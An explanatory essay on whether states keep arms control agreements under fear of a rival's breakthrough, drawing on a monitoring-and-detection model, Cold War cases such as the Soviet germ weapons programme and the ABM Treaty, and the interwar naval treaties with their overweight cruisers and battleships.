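# Do States Keep Technology Agreements When They Believe a Rival Is Close to a Breakthrough?

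## What does it mean to keep a technology agreement?

A technology agreement is a treaty, informal pledge or secret accord by which states limit, ban or share a weapon or a technology. Most are arms control agreements. The strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control in 1961 as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less violent and less costly to prepare for. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states.

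A party to such an agreement may come to believe that a rival is close to a breakthrough, meaning an advance that would give whoever makes it a large military advantage before others could respond. Race pressure is that belief and the urge to speed up that follows from it. The Soviet Union's behavior was nearly the reverse of what one might expect, which is that states break agreements when a rival is racing and keep them when the rival has stopped.

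President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that, at about the same time, the Soviet government decided to set up a large new programme built on the latest biotechnology. Moscow signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and kept expanding its programme. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles, much of it based in space, which would have made the Soviet Union's main weapon less effective if it had worked. Moscow protested but stayed in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which held both sides' missile defences to a low level, although it was already building one large radar in a place the treaty prohibited.

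Part of the explanation may be that Soviet officials wrongly thought the United States was still making germ weapons in secret. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas concluded that officials held this mistaken belief, according to *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012), which describes their history.

### Limits, bans, halts and sharing accords

A limit restricts the number, size or location of a weapon. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, for example, fixed the ratios between the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan. A ban forbids the weapon or activity altogether. A moratorium is a declared halt to an activity, usually without a treaty or agreed checks. The United States has observed one on nuclear explosive tests since 1992, according to the U.S. State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and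 Disarmament Agreements* (2025). In a sharing accord, the parties, usually allies, promise one another designs, materials or research results.

Technology agreements can combine restrictions with cooperation. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons forswear them, and in return they may develop civilian nuclear energy with international help. Agreements also differ in membership. The encyclopedia article *Arms Control and Arms Race* mainly distinguishes agreements tailored to one rivalry, such as the Washington treaty, from general ones that aim at every state. Another type is the supplier cartel, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, whose members agree not to export advanced missile technology to outsiders. A party to a two-sided treaty has one rival to watch, while a party to a general one may have a hundred. Members of a cartel have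 to worry about states that never promised anything.

Technology agreements are complicated to draft because almost every technology has both civilian and military uses. States want to curb a costly military competition without losing the civilian benefits, as Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception*. A ban on germ weapons, for example, has to allow vaccine production, but a laboratory that makes vaccines can hide weapons work.

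Agreements also vary in legal form. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue written for the U.S. Congress, covers formal treaties, informal arrangements and unilateral restraints. The U.S. State Department uses "compliance" and "violation" only for legally binding agreements, and "adherence" for political promises. This distinction matters less for the question of race pressure, because a frightened government can break a pledge as easily as a treaty, and probably more easily.

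### Five outcomes

A state that feels race pressure inside an agreement has roughly five courses open to it.

1. Full compliance: the state does what it promised. The United States destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons on 7 July 2023, and international inspectors verified it.
2. Hedging: the state makes permitted preparations to move fast if the agreement fails. The Reagan administration pursued its missile shield while a special legal unit checked every proposed test against the ABM Treaty.
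3. Circumvention: the state gains the forbidden advantage by means that the text does not forbid. After the Washington treaty cut their battleship fleets, the naval powers moved money and effort into aircraft carriers.
4. Covert violation: the state secretly does what the agreement forbids while claiming to comply. Germany's military evaded the disarmament clauses of the 1919 Versailles Treaty through the 1920s.
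5. Open exit: the state leaves by public notice, or publicly invokes a clause that loosens the limits. The United States withdrew on 22 November 2020 from the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew observation flights over one another's territory.

A state that openly withdraws from a treaty under its exit clause does not violate it. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), an influential article on why states obey treaties, stresses this point, though such a withdrawal may weaken the arrangements built around the treaty.

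The categories are less distinct than a numbered list suggests, because a rival may see covert violation in what a state considers hedging. The ABM Treaty, as Congress read it, forbade the Reagan administration to test "components" of a space-based defence. The Pentagon's lawyers approved each test because the item had too little power, or some other design feature that stopped it from working as a component. Outsiders could not necessarily see those features, and the rules that the lawyers applied were classified. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms. The United States had already pushed the limits of another agreement in the 1970s, when it put opaque shelters over missile silos during modification work despite a promise not to use deliberate concealment.

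States also move from one outcome to another, or stop partway. The U.S. State Department found that North Korea was already violating the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it announced its withdrawal in 2003. In 2023 the United States stopped sending Russia data and hosting its inspectors under New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces. It described this as a reversible response to Russian violations and kept to the treaty's central limits. The treaty expired in February 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Expiry is neither a breach nor a withdrawal, but a government that declines to replace a treaty may have the same motives as one that withdraws.

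A state can comply fully with a treaty that requires little of it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) illustrates this with a school board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears no more wrong notes there than in a district that has cut nothing, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise tend to sign treaties they can keep. Downs and his co-authors therefore judge a treaty by its "depth", the distance between what it requires and what the parties would have done without it. Keeping a shallow treaty shows little restraint. The superpowers' Cold War agreements look fairly shallow by this measure. The Congressional Research Service notes that they rarely forced either side to change its planned nuclear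 forces much.

### How states check on one another

Verification is how parties check that others comply. National technical means are a state's own satellites, seismic stations and other sensors, used without the other side's help. In on-site inspections, foreign or international inspectors enter the state being checked. How good the checks need to be depends largely on breakout time, the time a state would need to gain the forbidden capability after deciding to cheat. A yearly check may be enough if breakout takes five years, but it is nearly worthless if breakout takes a month.

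Inspections can make the inspected state less secure. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also learns where the base is weak. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency–security trade-off: checks that reveal enough to prove compliance may also reveal secrets that a rival can exploit. Their starkest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. If they are right, a state can comply with an agreement and still look guilty, and a nervous rival will usually assume that it is cheating.

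### The test

Three questions apply to every case: what leaders believed about the rival and when, what evidence they had for it, and whether they would have decided otherwise without that belief.

The date of a belief matters because a belief formed after a decision cannot have caused it, even if leaders use it to justify the decision. The term "leaders" also needs care because a government may not hold a single view. Using official Soviet documents, Podvig (2013) found no uniform Soviet view of the American missile shield. Policy emerged from dealings among the military, the defence industry and the political leadership, so one ministry could be alarmed by the shield while another welcomed the prospect of funding.

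The U.S. State Department usefully distinguishes a "violation", which it declares only when it has determined that a state broke its obligations, from a "compliance concern", which it records when it has reason for suspicion but the facts or the law remain in doubt. Leaders in a hurry sometimes confuse the two. Even an official accusation is not proof. In *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, the Federation of American Scientists complained that an earlier edition of the department's annual compliance report accused other states on little evidence. A state may sincerely and reasonably believe that a rival is cheating and still be wrong, and the rival may even have planted the belief. American disinformation in the late 1960s falsely implied a secret American germ weapons programme and may have strengthened the Soviet belief in one, according to findings by Leitenberg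 and Zilinskas reported in the Federation's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

The hardest thing to establish is whether the belief changed the decision, because no one can observe what the state would have done without it. Downs and colleagues suggest two baselines for judging a treaty, the position on the day of signature and the trend in the years before it, and they admit that both are crude. The same baselines help here. If a programme was growing before anyone mentioned the rival, the belief did not start it, though it may have made it larger. The Soviet germ weapons effort began decades before the 1972 ban, so Leitenberg and Zilinskas claim only that the false belief may have led to a massive expansion of work on anthrax.

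*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compares four violations using the same twelve questions, including what the violator hoped to gain and whether it had accepted the agreement willingly. None of the questions is about what the violator thought its rival was building.

### What the record leaves out

Historians have trouble judging whether an agreement succeeded, which Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, attributes to the shortage of documents from states such as the Soviet Union. *The Strategic Offense Initiative*, in Physics Today, opens with the complaint that writing on the American missile shield has relied almost exclusively on American sources. The public American record is also incomplete, because the State Department puts some of its findings in secret annexes.

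People who took part in the decisions fill some of these gaps, but they have reputations to protect. Gerold Yonas, the shield programme's first chief scientist, has always felt that it played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*, and he has gone through memoirs, Soviet documents and interviews to work out what happened. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, drew on official Soviet papers and concluded that the programme was not a decisive factor in moving arms control forward. Papers from the time deserve more weight than later recollections, but they are not neutral either, because an official who wants money for a programme has reason to write that the enemy is ahead.

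The worst gap in the record is undetected cheating, which makes broken agreements look kept. The Soviet biological weapons programme breached the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades, and outsiders learned its full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, as *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology recounts. Anyone counting kept agreements in 1985 would have had little more than suspicions of the breach. Some agreements now counted as kept may also have been broken in secret.

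Other distortions push the opposite way. Scholars of cheating naturally pick cases where somebody cheated, and Koch and colleagues concede that their own sample might be seen as skewed for this reason. Cases where fear of a rival stopped an agreement from being signed aren't counted, because there was nothing to keep or break.

For these reasons, there is no reliable figure for the percentage of agreements that states keep. Chayes and Chayes think no statistical method could produce one. They ask, for example, how to weigh Iraq's consistent respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Individual cases with dates and documents are better evidence.

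| Year | Agreement | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | Washington Naval Treaty, with the London treaties of 1930 and 1936 | Limit | Battleships and other large warships |
| 1943 | Quebec Agreement between the United States and Britain | Sharing accord (secret) | Atomic research |
| 1958 | Parallel American, Soviet and British pledges | Moratorium | Nuclear test explosions |
| 1963 | Limited Test Ban Treaty | Ban | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water |
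| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | Ban | Nuclear weapons in orbit |
| 1972 | Biological Weapons Convention | Ban | Germ and toxin weapons |
| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Limit | American and Soviet missile defences |
| 1987 | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | Ban | American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| 2010 | New START | Limit | American and Russian long-range nuclear forces |

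## Why would fear of a rival's breakthrough break an agreement?

No court can make a state keep a treaty, so a government that keeps one has to consider what it would lose if its rival did not. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) is still the standard account of this worry. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be a weapon of attack. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees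 that Germany aimed its fleet at Britain, but thinks the British often overlooked how exposed the Germans already were.

Fear alone can break down cooperation, even when everyone wants the same outcome. Jervis borrows an example from Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. They all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase the first rabbit he sees, because a rabbit is better than nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game, each player also gains by cheating a partner who cooperates, so greed as well as fear can lead players to cheat.

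Officials sometimes reason this way. A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, considered railway building near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it built a line and Russia did not, and would be much worse off if only Russia built. If both built, they would waste their money and end up roughly where they started. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It never mentioned the possibility of neither side building.

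How far a state can safely trust a rival depends mostly on what it would lose if that trust were misplaced. A state that could survive any sudden attack has time to wait for clear evidence of cheating, but a state that fears a rival's breakthrough believes it cannot wait. The American debate over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb was largely about how long the United States could safely be behind. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Soviets got the bomb first.

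Even sincere leaders can't bind their successors, and a promise not to arm gives little assurance if a state could benefit from breaking it before others can respond. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides would gain from a deal, but at least one would later have good reason to break it, and the other knows this in advance. Powell (2006) distinguishes it from an informational problem, in which each side has private knowledge and a reason to misrepresent it. A suspected breakthrough usually involves both problems. Only the rival knows how well its laboratories are doing, and even an honest report would not stop it from using a lead once it had one.

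### A deal without inspectors

Coe and Vaynman model these worries with two states that are dividing something they both want, such as territory. State A watches state B, which might arm. (The results are similar when each state can both watch and arm.) The game runs over many periods, each of which goes as follows.

1. A offers a split of the stakes, or else gives up on bargaining and acts against B. It might invade, impose sanctions or build up its own forces.
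2. B chooses whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to invest in new arms, which A cannot see directly. The attempt costs money and may fail.
4. At the start of the next period, A may receive a signal that B invested. The signal can miss an investment but never reports one that did not happen.

If B's attempt succeeds, everyone learns of it at once, because B wants to use its new strength to demand better terms.

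Without a deal, B stays closed and arms when it can. A then either puts up with this or responds with war or an arms race, and both states are poorer for it. Under a deal, B refrains from arming and A offers it more generous terms. If A catches B cheating, the deal ends and both go back to the costly alternative. When B admits no inspectors, and A relies on its own satellites and spies, a deal can hold only if

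δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

where

- δ (delta) is the weight a state puts on the next period compared with this one, between 0 and 1;
- λ (lambda) is the chance, in any one period, that B's attempt to arm succeeds;
- τ (tau) is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded;
- S is the joint gain from the deal, meaning the total value of the stakes minus what the two states would get without it;
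- k is what the attempt costs B;
- G is what B would gain by succeeding, compared with what it would get if A caught and punished it.

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating: the prize, multiplied by the probability of winning it and discounted because it arrives next period, minus the cost. The left side is B's expected loss. S is the most A can pay B for good behavior, since A would be better off without the deal if it paid more. B loses S if its attempt succeeds, which reveals the cheating (probability λ), or if the attempt fails and A detects it (probability τ(1 − λ)). The deal holds when the expected loss is at least as large as the expected gain.

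### How much detection is enough?

Some invented numbers show what happens as a breakthrough gets closer. Suppose δ is 0.95, S is 2, k is 0.1 and G is 6. In the model, the stakes are worth 1 per period, so at this discount they are worth 20 over all future periods, and the deal saves a tenth of that total.

If λ is 0.05, a programme takes twenty periods to succeed on average. The right side is then −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 6 = 0.185. The left side, 1.9 × (0.05 + 0.95τ), reaches 0.185 when τ is about 0.05, so a chance of detection of about 5% in each period is enough to deter B from cheating.

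Now suppose a technical advance raises λ to 0.3, so the same programme takes a little over three periods on average. The right side rises to 1.61, and A needs a detection chance of about 78%.

| Chance that arming succeeds in a period (λ) | Joint gain from the deal (S) | Cheater's gain (G) | Detection chance needed (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 6 | 5% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 6 | 16% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 6 | 43% |
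| 0.30 | 2 | 6 | 78% |
| 0.30 | 4 | 6 | 18% |
| 0.30 | 2 | 3 | 14% |

In the first four rows, B has not cheated and its intentions stay the same. Only the speed at which it could cheat changes, yet satellites that were easily good enough in the first row are far from good enough in the fourth. This is how race pressure can undo an agreement that both sides are keeping. The last two rows show that A can keep the deal even with fairly poor detection if the deal becomes more valuable or the gain from cheating becomes smaller.

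The gain from cheating depends partly on what the agreement allows. Coe and Vaynman point out that a treaty limiting a capable state to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one limiting it to none, because a few secret weapons matter much less to a state that already has a hundred. Some weapons are also easier to monitor than others. Warships are large and look nothing like civilian ships, so a rival can count them from outside, while cyber weapons are neither large nor distinctive.

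The table is only an illustration. Coe and Vaynman assume that each period is short, so that λ and k are small and A can react quickly, and a value of 0.3 stretches that assumption. The example also holds S and G fixed, although in the model both depend on what would happen without a deal. That changes as arming gets easier, since a state that could arm fast under a treaty could also arm fast without one. With the payoffs fixed, no amount of detection would save the deal once λ passed about 0.35, but this threshold is a product of the simplification and should not be taken as real.

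Both states in the model know all these quantities, and A is unsure only whether B has invested. This is a more serious limitation for the question of what frightened states do, because it leaves out a government that wrongly thinks its rival is three months from success, or a spy who reports a programme that does not exist. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much, but that deals get harder to sustain as the rate rises, because a state has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway.

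### When a close breakthrough does no harm

In the model, if B could allow monitoring without weakening its security, the two states would always make a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. They would do so even if B could quickly gain a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly.

Suppose monitoring is perfect. If B cheats, A knows at once and takes as long to respond as it would have without a treaty. Signing therefore leaves A no weaker and B no stronger than they would otherwise have been, and both save the cost of arming in the meantime. Monitoring doesn't need to be perfect, because B is strictly better off under the deal and so has something to lose by cheating. On this account, the threat to an agreement is being unable to see whether the rival is pursuing a breakthrough, not how close the breakthrough is.

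The argument holds only if A can respond as fast under the treaty as without it. If the treaty made A close its laboratories and disperse its scientists, A would be worse off when B broke out than it would have been without the treaty. Jervis worries about this loss from misplaced trust. Hedging can solve the problem, but it may look like a covert violation.

### What else inspectors see

Perfect monitoring is rare because inspectors learn things that have nothing to do with the treaty. They see where a base is weak and how good the permitted weapons are, and some of them may be spies. A may then do better in a war or an arms race than it would have before the inspections. This creates a second commitment problem, this time on A's side, because A cannot credibly promise not to use what it has learned.

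B must be open enough for A to detect cheating, but not so open that A would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If reassuring A takes more openness than is safe for B, no deal is possible. B can also expel the inspectors and race openly, an option that does not exist in a deal without inspections. The deal survives only if the stakes are large enough to give A at least what it could get by exploiting B's openness, and B at least what it could get by expelling the inspectors.

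When a breakthrough is closer, A needs more openness, as the table suggests. B also has more reason to expel the inspectors and race, so the deal can allow less openness without collapsing.

The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology and the state. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb, with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow, so inspectors can watch them without going near much else. Weapons work is quick and small, and can pass for ordinary explosives testing at many military bases, so checking for it means opening those bases. Inspections also reveal fewer secrets in a country where private firms own the relevant sites and a free press already reports on most things. In a closed state, the same visits may expose corruption, unrest in the army or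 the leader's personal security arrangements.

They find the pattern in the disputes over Iraq's weapons, in interwar disarmament talks and in the negotiations over intermediate-range missiles. They chose these cases themselves, for variety, but included successes as well as failures.

### Attacking before the rival finishes

A state that fears a rival's breakthrough can go beyond cheating or leaving the agreement and start a preventive war, which Levy's *Preventive War* defines as using military force to head off an adverse shift in the distribution of power. Theorists used to assume that such shifts simply happen, for example because one economy grows faster than another. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) observe that most large and rapid shifts come instead from deliberate military investment, which a threat can deter.

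If the rival could see every such investment, their model predicts peace, however large the potential shift of power. The threat of a preventive war would be credible, so no state would waste money on a programme bound to provoke one. But a state that can hide its programme may try to finish it before anyone notices. Its rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists. War becomes more likely as information gets worse, and as the feared shift grows relative to the losses from fighting.

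Their main example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, written for a general audience, Debs and Monteiro (2013) argue that Washington invaded mainly to stop a suspected nuclear programme, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made it much less willing to accept a small chance of being wrong. Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to make them. North Korea did have a nuclear programme, but the United States did not invade. Debs and Monteiro argue that this was because North Korea's conventional forces could do terrible damage to America and its allies, while Iraq looked easy to defeat.

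The political scientist David Lake disagrees. He attributes the Iraq War to wishful thinking on both sides, and says that poor information and weak promises are constant features of world politics, so they cannot explain why America attacked one country and spared another. Debs and Monteiro reply that these problems are always present but vary in severity from case to case. This seems a fair answer on the choice of target, but it doesn't explain where the fear came from. They accept that their framework cannot explain why the Bush administration thought an Iraqi bomb would change so much.

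Coe and Vaynman accept that hidden arming can lead to war, but ask why it stayed hidden. They argue that the trade-off between transparency and security led Iraq to resist inspections, which produced the uncertainty that Debs and Monteiro start from.

In other models, power shifts are less likely to lead to war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* drops the usual assumption that states know what future shifts will be, and has them estimate those shifts from past and present strength. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than the standard theory predicts. *Hedging for Better Bets* models states that are unsure whether their interests really conflict. A declining state can respond to a rising one with limited containment short of war. The rising state then has less to gain from faking cooperation, so its cooperation is better evidence of its goals. Preventive war is then rational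 only when the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible.

### Do intentions matter more than monitoring?

Some strategists think that incompatible goals alone explain why agreements fail. The best known is Colin Gray, a co-founder of the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia. In *House of Cards* (1992), Gray described what he called the arms control paradox, in which the more two states want to fight each other, the less interested they are in seriously limiting their weapons. He concluded that states can reach only unimportant agreements. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, notes that the United States neither wants nor needs a treaty limiting the arms of Britain or France. He thinks that Russia and China will not accept meaningful limits, because their build-ups serve their aim of replacing the American-led order.

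Gray had questioned the idea of an arms race well before this, in a 1982 paper that his institute has republished in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Gray, 2026). The paper suggests that the "arms race" is mainly a metaphor, and that Western officials who took it literally came to believe they could control weapons while ignoring politics. In Gray's view, Soviet arms programmes varied with the five-year planning cycle and the general level of American defence spending, and responded much less to individual American weapons, except in narrow tactical ways. If he is right, news of one American breakthrough would rarely have changed what Moscow set out to build.

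Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, extends the argument to a century of American practice. She says that Washington complies strictly with its treaties, while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient and use them to hold back American programmes. She also rejects the belief that American weapons cause rivals to arm and that American restraint stops them. The United States stopped nuclear testing in the 1990s and almost stopped modernising its nuclear forces, and according to Dodge no adversary reciprocated. China has since begun a major nuclear build-up.

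Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The claim about American compliance is too generous, because Washington put shelters over its missile silos in the 1970s. Dodge also cites the growth in Soviet warheads after the 1972 agreements, but those agreements limited missile defences and launchers, not the number of warheads on each missile. The build-up may show that the limits were shallow, but it is not evidence that Moscow ignored them.

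Gray's paradox treats hostility as a reason not to agree, but enemies can want to avoid an accidental war, or to spend less on preparing for a deliberate one. CISSM's *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019), from the University of Maryland, traces this logic to Schelling and Halperin. States also sign agreements to gain an advantage, one of the purposes that *The Purposes of Arms Control* identifies. Gray himself says the ABM Treaty served Moscow by closing off a contest in advanced technology. He could reply that the treaty was therefore a bad bargain for Washington, but that would not show that enemies cannot make important agreements.

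In the most direct answer to this question, Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring is good enough, a state will detect its rival's cheating at once and respond, so it doesn't matter whether the rival is peaceful or aggressive. Even a government that wants superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so ambition alone does not rule out a deal.

This answer assumes that A will act on what it detects, and Gray's followers have good reason to doubt that. Keith Payne, who founded the institute with Gray, argues in the foreword to Dodge's study that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violators because it wants to protect the negotiating process. Since τ is the chance that A both detects cheating and responds to it, a government that detects all cheating but ignores most of it has a low τ.

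*To Arms Control or Not* (2010) compares the 19th-century naval rivalry between Britain and France, who never negotiated limits, with the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, who negotiated for decades. It tests three explanations for the difference: how the rivals measured their relative strength, how good their intelligence was, and whether they tied the arms competition to their wider diplomatic relationship. Only the last explained much of it. This partly supports Gray, since politics mattered more than intelligence. But the superpowers were bitter enemies, and his paradox implies that they should have had the least to negotiate about. The comparison covers only two cases, and it explains why rivals negotiate, not whether they keep their agreements.

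The two views make different predictions about when agreements fail. If political goals decide whether agreements last, states that broke them should mostly have started their forbidden programmes before they became alarmed about a rival, and continued after the alarm had passed. If Coe and Vaynman are right, agreements should fail when a technology becomes quicker to develop or harder to detect, even between states whose aims have not changed.

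## Did the naval treaties hold once rivals rearmed?

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited weapons that outsiders could see from shore. At the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922, five powers agreed to cut back their capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but less heavily armoured battlecruisers. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) gives the long-run limits as 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun wider than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the parties would start none for ten years. A party had to give two years' notice to leave, and the treaty could not end before 31 December 1936.

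This was a deep agreement in the sense Downs and his colleagues use, because the parties gave up ships they were already building. The United States agreed to scrap thirteen unfinished capital ships and Japan six, although each country could convert two into aircraft carriers.

Japan's planners doubted they could win a battle in the western Pacific with three-fifths of the American tonnage. Admiral Tomosaburo Kato, the navy minister, accepted the ratio in return for a freeze on fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, this improved Japan's odds because an American fleet would have to fight without forward bases. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's cables, so the U.S. government knew roughly what Japan would accept.

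### Counting ships and weighing them

The treaty did not provide for inspections. Instead, each party had to tell the others when it laid the keel of a new capital ship or carrier, and give the ship's displacement, length, beam and draught. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of arms agreements between the world wars, found no sign that the naval negotiators considered an inspection body. Governments also refused inspections of their armies and air forces.

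Navies checked each other's reports mainly through attachés, the officers they posted to their embassies, with help from spies, codebreakers and newspapers. No country could have hidden a whole extra battle fleet, because a battleship takes years to build, only a few yards in any country can hold one, a legislature usually has to vote the money, and the finished ship visits foreign ports.

Weight was much harder to check. The treaties measured "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea but without fuel or reserve boiler water. A hull the size of the German battleship *Bismarck*, about 790 feet long at the waterline and 118 feet wide, sinks roughly an inch for every 150 tons added, so an undeclared 6,700 tons would make it float three to four feet deeper. A full load of fuel has about the same effect, so an attaché on the quay could count ships well but only guess at their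 tonnage.

The attachés rarely complained, except about the Pacific islands that Japan governed under a League of Nations mandate, which naval observers could not visit. American officers became convinced that Japan was secretly fortifying the islands, and some who had once scorned inspection began to want it. The agency's study found nothing in Japanese records to support the suspicion, and the forts probably did not exist. The cheating that did occur was in the weight of ships that the Americans could see.

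### Cruisers, and a second treaty

The Washington treaty set separate limits on the size and total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It limited all smaller surface warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit their number. The powers soon competed in "treaty cruisers" built to both limits. France and Japan also built submarines to make up for their smaller battle fleets, according to Pen and Sword's description of its book *Warships After London*. The treaty permitted all of this, so it was circumvention rather than a violation. The United States joined in slowly. Congress authorised eight of the large cruisers but at first funded only two, and President Calvin Coolidge did not intervene.

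A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to extend the limits to cruisers. The British insisted on keeping more cruisers than anyone else, and an American admiral threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by America's "unlimited wealth". The Wall Street crash of 1929 made governments more eager to save money, and in 1930 they tried again in London.

By then Admiral Kanji Kato, who had led the opposition to the Washington treaty inside the Japanese navy, was the navy's chief of staff. He wanted 70 percent of American strength in the smaller warships. The compromise gave Japan 69.75 percent overall but little more than 60 percent in heavy cruisers, the type with 8-inch guns that admirals on both sides considered essential. To soften this, the United States promised not to finish its last heavy cruiser until 1938. Japan's ratio in that class would be 72.2 percent in 1935 and would then fall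 each time the Americans completed a ship. The terms would therefore get worse for Japan at about the time the treaty came up for renewal.

Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi argued that Japan could not win an arms race, and with the emperor's help he overcame Kato's resistance. A fistfight broke out in the Japanese delegation in London. A few weeks after the treaty won final approval in Tokyo, a gunman shot Hamaguchi, who eventually died of his wounds. Kato spent the following years forcing the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

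### Japan gives notice

Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, reported that Foreign Minister Koki Hirota told Japan's parliament early in 1934 that he doubted it was rational to limit navies by ratio. That October the Naval General Staff ordered designs for a battleship with at least eight 46 cm (18.1-inch) guns, two inches wider than the treaty allowed, according to Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018). About two months later, at the end of December, the Japanese ambassador in Washington, Hiroshi Saito, gave the two years' notice required to end the treaty. He objected to the ratio system and added that Japan had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement".

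Neither the order nor the notice broke the treaty, which restricted building and acquiring ships but not designing them. In arms control terms, Japan was hedging and then left openly. At the second London conference, which opened in December 1935, Japan's delegates demanded a "common upper limit", meaning equality with the two largest navies. The British and Americans refused, and the Japanese walked out on 15 January 1936.

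Japan followed the treaties' formal procedures until the Washington and London limits expired on 31 December 1936. That month, it invoked a clause of the 1930 agreement to exceed its submarine allowance. American officials thanked it for its "forthcoming action", according to a published U.S. State Department memorandum. Workers at Kure laid the keel of the first giant battleship, *Yamato*, in November 1937.

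### Overweight ships

Japan, Italy and Germany had meanwhile been building ships heavier than they admitted.

| Ships | Declared standard tonnage | Actual standard tonnage (approximate) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's *Mogami* class cruisers | 8,500 | 11,000 | 30% |
| Italy's *Zara* class heavy cruisers | 10,000 | 11,500 | 15% |
| Germany's *Bismarck* | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

Japan combined several ways around the treaties in its *Mogami* class. It had used up its allowance of heavy cruisers, so it gave these ships 6-inch guns, which put them in the lighter class. The designers planned from the start to replace these with 8-inch guns, and the navy did so after the treaties had lapsed. The guns were a hedge, but Japan also understated the ships' tonnage, which was a covert violation because they exceeded the 10,000-ton ceiling for any cruiser.

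Germany's promises came from a separate bargain. In June 1935 Hitler offered to hold his fleet to 35 percent of the British one, and told his negotiators to discuss nothing else until London accepted. The British Admiralty wanted the deal because it would provide information about German shipbuilding and prevent a race to build more ships. Hitler gave up little, since Germany would need years to reach 35 percent. A further Anglo-German agreement in 1937 added limits on the size of individual ships and a duty to report their details.

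The agency's 1968 study wrongly concluded that the evidence did not support the charge that Germany built oversized battleships. The judges at Nuremberg found that Germany had falsified the displacement of its capital ships by about 20 percent, which matches the known weight of *Bismarck*. The study was probably too generous about the naval agreements in general, and it used that favorable assessment to argue that states keep treaties they negotiate freely and break those imposed on them.

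The democracies did not fully comply either. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were about 3,000 tons over their 33,000-ton limit. The navy justified the excess by citing a clause that allowed extra protection for existing ships, which was at best a strained reading.

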